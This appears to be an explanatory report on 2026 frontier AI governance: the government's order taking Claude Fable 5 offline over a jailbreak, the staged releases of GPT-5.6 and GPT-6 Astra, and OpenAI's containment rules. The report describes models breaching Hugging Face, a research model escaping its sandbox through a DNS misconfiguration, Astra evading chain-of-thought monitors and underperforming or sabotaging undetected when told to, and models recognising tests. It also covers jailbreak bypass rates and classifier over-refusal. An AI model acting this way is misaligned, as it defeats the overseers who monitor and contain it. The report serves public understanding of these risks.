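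### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

The license requirement applied to people abroad and to foreign nationals in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Neither a credit card nor an American internet address shows citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software, whose users Anthropic doesn't know. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

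According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular activity. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg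 Traurig called the requirement the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Using a hosted model probably isn't an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has said that potential access isn't a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

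Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training their own model on them. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Although this reconstruction is possible with a lot of work, the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The essay also finds a mismatch in the letter, which cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China but restricted every foreign national.

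*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote it the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought export law clearly suited the weights and arguably covered dangerous answers. He doubted that it covered all remote use, and noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later because of negotiations, not a court ruling, so the department could use the same legal theory again.

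### The disputed jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, presented the order as a last resort. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

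Anthropic, however, said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, Anthropic added that Fable had in one case also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had since tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

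Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to the administration, arguing that other leading models had the same issue.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported cases gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Fable differs from Mythos only in its safeguards, so an official who sees one gap in them may reasonably worry about others.

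It is unclear how thoroughly the government investigated Amazon's finding before acting. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, so any testing of the finding in that time must have been quick.

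The government may also have been concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. Fortune (2026) cited a report that officials suspected such access, though Fortune could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA found its changes insufficient and asked for more, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

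The main change was a new classifier trained to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A 99% block rate would not by itself stop a persistent attacker, so Anthropic also needs to notice accounts that keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

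To stop Amazon's technique, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, including routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had deliberately given Fable's safeguards a "safety margin", so they refused many requests that were probably innocent. The company believed Amazon's technique had bypassed the safeguards only within this margin.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account and the official's are both secondhand, and they are hard to reconcile unless the researchers considered the safeguards strong overall but wanted one gap closed.

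The models returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that on June 26 the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. This version had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because its users were vetted. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's other members, including those abroad.

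Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
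- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the third because it required little more than asking the model to fix some code. A common scale would have given both sides a way to describe their disagreement in June, but someone would still have had to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

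### What customers lost

Users lost access to Fable less than four days after its release and went without it for more than 18 days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so app users could switch to Opus 4.8, but companies that had built Fable into their own software had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect uses, such as tools that automatically adopt the newest model, and to check whether a substitute would meet their commitments to customers and industry rules.

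Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the government had issued its order for security reasons. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

Fable was also less useful when it came back. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Others objected to Anthropic's plan to make subscribers pay separately for Fable after a short period. The plan had no obvious connection to the government's concerns.

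The shutdown was quick because Anthropic ran the only copies of the model. That control also makes a rollback possible, and it means a government that wants to restrict access has to order only one company.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. On June 24, Sam Altman told employees that the company would begin with a few partners at the government's request, as The Information first reported. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

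The preview began on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 government-approved companies took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. The company said it supplied names and the government responded with feedback. Clearance gives officials a say over individual customers, which "shared" does not convey.

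OpenAI wrote in the announcement that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and international partners. It had agreed to the arrangement because it considered this the surest path to a broad release within weeks.

The announcement also gave a safety reason for the phased release. OpenAI said that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, but that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. Altman's post on X suggests that OpenAI would not have staged the release for this reason alone, since he wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch".

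OpenAI used the preview to find out how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. The twenty approved companies were well suited to showing this, but could reveal much less about misuse. To test its safeguards against misuse, OpenAI relied on hired experts and 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", and the company announced the release that night. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the company was also expanding the preview globally in the meantime. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* confirmed that all three models became generally available on July 9.

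| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | License requirement, with penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before release |
| First organizations allowed access | More than 100, to Mythos 5 | Around 20 |
| What came before general access | Repeated fixes and a new classifier | More testing and meetings |
| Time without general access | More than 18 days | 13 days |

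OpenAI's customers faced less disruption, mainly because they did not yet depend on the model. Holding up a model is much less disruptive if the government does it before release.

### Government review or informal licensing

There are good reasons for the government to review the most capable models. A developer that profits from a release is poorly placed to be the only judge of its safety, and outside evaluators have often had only days to test a model. The government can contribute classified knowledge of threats and start protecting its own systems before attackers get similar tools. It can also hold all American developers to the same standard, whereas a single cautious company may lose its customers to a rival. Anthropic accepts much of this. Earlier in June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessments found the risk unacceptable, with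 protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

Critics mainly object to how the government acted. A licensing system normally has public criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the country had acquired an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one. Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. He said none was required, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications.

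A White House official disputed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had received a green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was formally correct, since OpenAI had received only a request. But a month earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, and OpenAI had seen those tools used two weeks before it agreed to the preview.

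In Anthropic's case the licensing was formal, because the letter explicitly required a license. The charge therefore seems well founded for both releases, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short preview without any implied threat.

Favoritism is also hard to rule out without published criteria. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But this does not prove the order was a punishment, since Amazon had reported a real bypass and the government soon restricted OpenAI as well. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the think tank Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries more about what the same secrecy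 would permit, such as giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

### How the voluntary process works now

The departments finished the framework by their early August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. The executive order makes the tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting about the framework agreed to it.

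Based on the order and what attendees told reporters, the process works roughly as follows. A developer with a promising model asks the government whether it qualifies, and the NSA's director decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, while officials test it and help choose the trusted partners. The partners then get early access, and the developer sets the public release date. The order doesn't require developers to follow these steps, but those considering skipping them have to take into account what happened to Fable.

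The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving out open models is a significant gap because nobody can recall them after release. The gap does less harm while open models remain well below the government's threshold, but the public cannot check whether they do.

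Secrecy also favors large companies. Those at the meeting know what the government expects, while a smaller developer may not know whether its next model will qualify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for publication, and that open-source developers were largely missing from the companies that saw the framework in advance. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect UK AISI's tests.

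### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. The Center for American Progress wants one that lets the president restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. In August the center named the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts.

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

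Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to formal licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

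An explicit approval requirement would at least settle whether the government has the power it used in June, but it would not make decisions fair unless the law also set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. It could also be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, developers would work under the present voluntary process until mid-2028.

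## The GPT-6 Astra launch and the releases after it, August–December 2026

In early August 2026, while the White House was settling its review framework, OpenAI was testing its upcoming model, Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only "High".

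### The Critical threshold

A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Before it was sure, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, added protection for the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra's chain of thought wherever the model acted as an agent, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organizations test the model.

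Besides the threshold, the other cause of the delay was the July breach of Hugging Face by different OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited both as signs of growing risk. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back a large reinforcement learning run for later versions until August 28.

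By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

The benchmark results were less dramatic. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The new version may be harder, but Astra's perfect score on the old one does not mean that it can exploit any flaw. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises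 For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* compared Astra's 100% on the old version with Sol's 5.5% on the new one. Astra's actual lead was 21.5 percentage points on the old version and 33.5 on the new one.

### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI needed to guard against people using Astra to attack others and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. It published results on both.

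| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went after off-limits targets during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in risky computer tasks | 22.0% | 2.4% |

On the first test, the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Even so, if ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would still work 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts, and searches for misuse after the fact. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from those accounts. The test set contains only known jailbreaks, and attackers will look for new ones.

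OpenAI based the second test on the Hugging Face breach. It gave each model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In the launch post two days later, OpenAI put Sol's rate at 48%. The difference hardly affects the comparison, but it suggests that the rate depends on how OpenAI sets up the test.

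A result of zero attempts also means little without the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 1,000 tests with a rate of up to 0.3%. Either rate would matter for a model that performs millions of tasks. More tests of the same kind would not help if Astra had recognized the trap, and Apollo Research had found that Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, describes this awareness as a problem for fixed tests, along with uncertainty about whether their results hold outside the laboratory.

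Simulated office work is a closer match to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. This improvement was much smaller than the fall from 56% to zero, and some of it may reflect misbehavior that was harder to detect in Astra than in Sol.

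### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors for AI agents read the chain of thought as well as the actions, because a model that intends to cheat often writes down its intention first. Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating and better at controlling what it wrote. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

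OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simple tasks and to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps, which leaves less to read. Astra still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning that a complex task requires. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text.

These experiments show that Astra can evade monitoring when asked to, but not that it would do so unasked. The other tests suggest that it breaks fewer rules than Sol. However, monitors find fewer violations both when a model breaks fewer rules and when it hides its violations better, which makes the two models difficult to compare. The clearest evidence would come from tests in which a violation, such as connecting to a forbidden server, leaves a record regardless of what the model writes.

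### The monitor that can stop a task

OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that checks all of its work involving tools, such as browsing or running code. Classifiers examine the model's reasoning and actions, and the system automatically stops activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task stops without a user review, since there may be no one watching.

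OpenAI warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because each action is another chance for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, it would interrupt 0.2% of 20-action tasks but 39% of 5,000-action tasks. Astra's main attraction was that it could do long tasks alone, so the customers it suited best were likely to get the most false alarms. If a company ran such a task overnight through the API, a false alarm could stop it for hours before anyone noticed.

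Security teams also had difficulty because the launch version would review code and write patches but would not write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI first made advanced security work available to a small group of testers and promised Daybreak members looser safeguards in the following weeks.

Monitoring also uses scarce chips, and OpenAI described the extra computing as significant. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put it at 20% during development and reported that customers would not pay for it directly. If the monitor added as much in public use, a service running at 75% of its capacity would rise to 90%. A safeguard can thus create a shortage of computing that slows the rollout.

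### Who got Astra, and when

OpenAI launched Astra on Thursday, September 3, starting with a limited set of organizations, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified as Daybreak members. In its announcement, OpenAI promised access "over the coming days" to everyone on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and to API customers.

| Date | Who could use Astra | Conditions |
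|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Selected Daybreak organizations | Advanced security work only for a small group of testers |
| By September 4 | Pro and Enterprise | Enterprise administrators had to switch it on |
| From September 4 | Plus, with Business at about the same time | Plus subscribers could use it only in Work and Codex |
| By September 7 | All four plans and the API | As above |

The date for Plus comes from a post by Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex. Notebookcheck reports that he wrote a day after the launch that the rollout had reached Plus as well. The date for Pro and Enterprise is inferred from his wording, which implies that other plans were already getting the model. Free Press Journal also reports that Plus and Business got access last.

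Some reports say instead that subscribers had no date for access, which was true for the first day or so. Sam Altman wrote then that he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but could not promise it. News sites updated their articles as access widened. Free Press Journal's page, last changed on September 7, still has a photo caption saying paying users have no date, although the article reports that they all have access.

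Most subscribers therefore waited between one and four days. Many complained under OpenAI employees' launch posts on X, especially Pro subscribers, who pay the most and were used to getting new models first. Altman called the rollout "messy" and apologized within hours of the launch. He admitted that OpenAI had also struggled to publish its announcement that day.

As compensation, OpenAI credited paying users with one usage reset for each day they waited. A reset restores a used-up allowance, so it helps only subscribers who reach their limit. Resets also use the company's computing capacity rather than its money, and letting people save them for later at least spread out the extra demand.

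### Safety and capacity as reasons for the order

OpenAI released Astra to businesses first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic had made the same argument for a head start with Mythos, but Astra's was far shorter. Serious flaws found with Mythos Preview had taken two weeks on average to patch, so Daybreak members could not have fixed much before Plus subscribers got Astra a day later.

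The restrictions on hacking protected the public more than the order of access did. They applied to subscribers throughout, and OpenAI planned to relax them only for vetted users, over a period of weeks, so making Plus subscribers wait until Friday added little security.

A better safety reason for a small first stage was that OpenAI was putting a new monitor into public use and expected it to stop some legitimate tasks. A few organizations in direct contact with the company could report those mistakes before millions of people encountered them. One day is long enough to notice that a monitor stops far too many tasks, but not to detect rare failures.

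A week later, on September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, explicitly citing the amount of computing power Astra was using. The explanation is believable because the company was turning away revenue, as it had in November 2023. Capacity had therefore probably influenced the pace of the rollout from the start, even though the announcement attributed the careful deployment to safety.

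The shortage also affected later limits. OpenAI eventually offered GPT-6 Pro, a version powered by Astra, to Business customers in ordinary chats. It allowed standard-plan customers 15 messages a month and premium-plan customers 50 a week, or about 14 times as many over a month.

### Staging or expectations

The wait was short, and OpenAI gave customers access within days, as it had promised. Most of the fault was in what customers had been led to expect.

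Two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it would make Astra available soon but limit access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Readers could reasonably conclude that everyone would get the ordinary model at once and only security researchers would have to wait. On launch day, the company called Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed", but only selected organizations could use it, and subscribers who opened ChatGPT found the old model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

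In OpenAI's defense, GPT-5.6 had also gone to a small group first, as 9to5Mac noted. But OpenAI ran that preview at the government's request, so subscribers had little reason to treat it as a precedent.

The announcement promised Astra to "all" Plus users but also did not mention that they would get it only in Codex and in Work, an agent for longer jobs. Using Astra in the ordinary chat window required a Pro plan, so Plus users would not get it there by waiting, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained their best option. Some Plus subscribers must have assumed that the rollout had not reached them yet.

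OpenAI could have avoided most of the anger by publishing a table of plans, products and expected dates on September 1. The one real weakness in the staging itself was that the announcement did not say what had to happen before the next group got access. If the company had said it was waiting for servers, or for the monitor's false alarm rate to fall below a set level, customers could have judged whether the wait was worthwhile.

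OpenAI returned to its usual release order with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that followed around the end of September. Pro subscribers got access first, then Plus, Business, Enterprise and education customers (OpenAI, 2026). API prices were $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, a research model found a way out of OpenAI's supposedly isolated training systems, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. While working as an agent on a training task that involved searching for information, the model exploited a faulty setting in the DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the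 work went on for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent ways. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company eventually aims for a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but accepts that AI is too unpredictable to match their rigor yet.

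EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing for release, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. GPT-6.1 Sol came out around the end of September, so the larger Astra model was probably due at about the same time. This is a rare public example of a developer withholding a finished or nearly finished model on safety grounds when its predecessor was already on sale. OpenAI did not say which standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was.

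By mid-November, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2. It rated both the Astra version and the cheaper Sol version Critical for cybersecurity, the same rating that had delayed GPT-6 Astra for weeks in August.

### OpenAI's November rules

On November 18, OpenAI said it now requires a safety review of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

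| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm at that stage. The models have not finished their safety training, and nobody reviews most of their actions. Research projects can also be larger than anything customers run. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If each agent took 1,000 actions, the total would have been ten million.

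Three barriers surround a research model: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the monitor alerts security staff and automatically halts the work.

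A central system, Control Room, can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works on the servers that run the model, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function. The September incident suggests that the automatic halt is the more important change, at least for violations that a computer can recognize. Most of the two and a half hours passed between when a person started looking and when the work stopped, and a faster switch helps only after someone decides to use it.

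Moving a model to staff use removes its containment, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can read it. Some of these tests replay employees' past coding sessions to see what the model would have done. Employees then use the model with the same classifiers against hacking and biological weapons as the public version. In Codex, a separate automatic reviewer normally checks risky actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, hires outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alarms from staff use.

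A required review does not guarantee a cautious decision. In April 2025, OpenAI considered its testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o and released it anyway. OpenAI also still reviews its own releases. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The same leadership is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. OpenAI concedes that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases.

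### Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2

Anthropic released its next major model on November 9, a week before testers had OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The company again offered one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved users, so ordinary customers did not have to wait while security companies used the new model first.

The approach avoids the complaint OpenAI's subscribers had about Astra, but it relies more on the safeguards. Anthropic's evidence had weaknesses similar to OpenAI's. Help Net Security reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made its behavior in real use harder to predict. In a test by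 the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A good score from a model that nearly always suspects a test may not show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Two weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

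The main argument for restricting a model to the developer's own employees is that it limits misuse. The developer knows who its employees are, can monitor everything they do with the model and can withdraw it within minutes. Criminals have no account to steal and no public interface on which to try thousands of jailbreaks. A company that is unsure about a model could also keep studying it without exposing anyone else to the model's mistakes.

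Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but said it might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

OpenAI's own record supports Anthropic's objection, since three of its models caused problems while no customer was using them. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but it still harmed an outside company. The model that reached a chatbot in September was still in training. OpenAI paused access to a third model, built for long tasks, after staff use revealed misbehavior that the tests had missed.

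Internal use can be more dangerous than customer use in some respects. A customer's agent can damage the customer's files, while an employee's agent may be able to change the code of the next model or of the monitors that watch it. The Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards for a Critical model even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Keeping models internal also removes sources of information. Members of the public found the problems with Bing and Gemini, which they could not have done without access to the models. Developers publish system cards with releases, so a model that is never released may never get one. Even the outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in December may not publish what they find about internal models, at least under Transluce's terms. If companies keep their best models to themselves, the public will depend on those companies to report what goes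 wrong.

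## How developers disclose failures and what the law requires, 2023–2026

Developers report failures through six main channels. Each reaches different readers, and most failures appear in only one or two of them.

| Channel | Usual contents | Usual omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Status page | Affected services, times, progress of the repair | Cause, number of users affected |
| Executive's post | A short admission, apology or promise | Figures and technical detail |
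| Postmortem | Cause, timeline, remedy | Often the extent of the damage |
| System card | Tests before release, known risks, safeguards | Failures discovered after release |
| Notice to affected parties | What happened to the recipient's data or systems | Other victims |
| Report to a regulator | Whatever the law asks for | Varies; the public rarely sees the report |

Executives' social media posts are often the first disclosure because they need little preparation. On July 21, 2026, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI had suffered "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In September, he posted an apology for the Astra rollout.

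A system card comes out with the model, so it can't describe what users discover later. It may also leave out tests the developer distrusts. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with some passages redacted. For one on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed the redacted text to technical employees and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, asking both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. The public still has to trust the reviewers, but those outside the company can object to the redactions.

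Notices to affected parties are usually private. They can be more specific than public disclosures because recipients need to know which passwords to change.

### What a status page can hide

On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's status page notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed degraded performance for GPT-6.1 Sol in three parts of the API. Its only explanation was that the company was investigating "a potential issue for the listed services". On November 19, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for gpt-6 Luna API requests* (2026) used the same text for a partial outage of a different model. Both notices were ten minutes old or less, so OpenAI may not have known the cause yet. But customers could not tell from either notice what share of requests was failing.

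According to a note at the top of both pages, OpenAI calculates availability across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and an individual customer's availability may differ. The difference can be large. Suppose one model handles 2% of all requests and fails completely for six of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. If OpenAI weights availability by requests, the outage lowers the overall figure from 100% to 99.98%, while a company that uses only that model has 99.17% availability. If the company's one nightly job is scheduled for those six hours, it loses that night's work.

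A fault that affects a single account would not show up in the overall figure, so customers who want to know their own availability have to count their own failed requests.

### The ChatGPT data leak of March 2023

OpenAI published one of the first detailed postmortems of a chatbot failure in March 2023, after ChatGPT showed some users other people's data.

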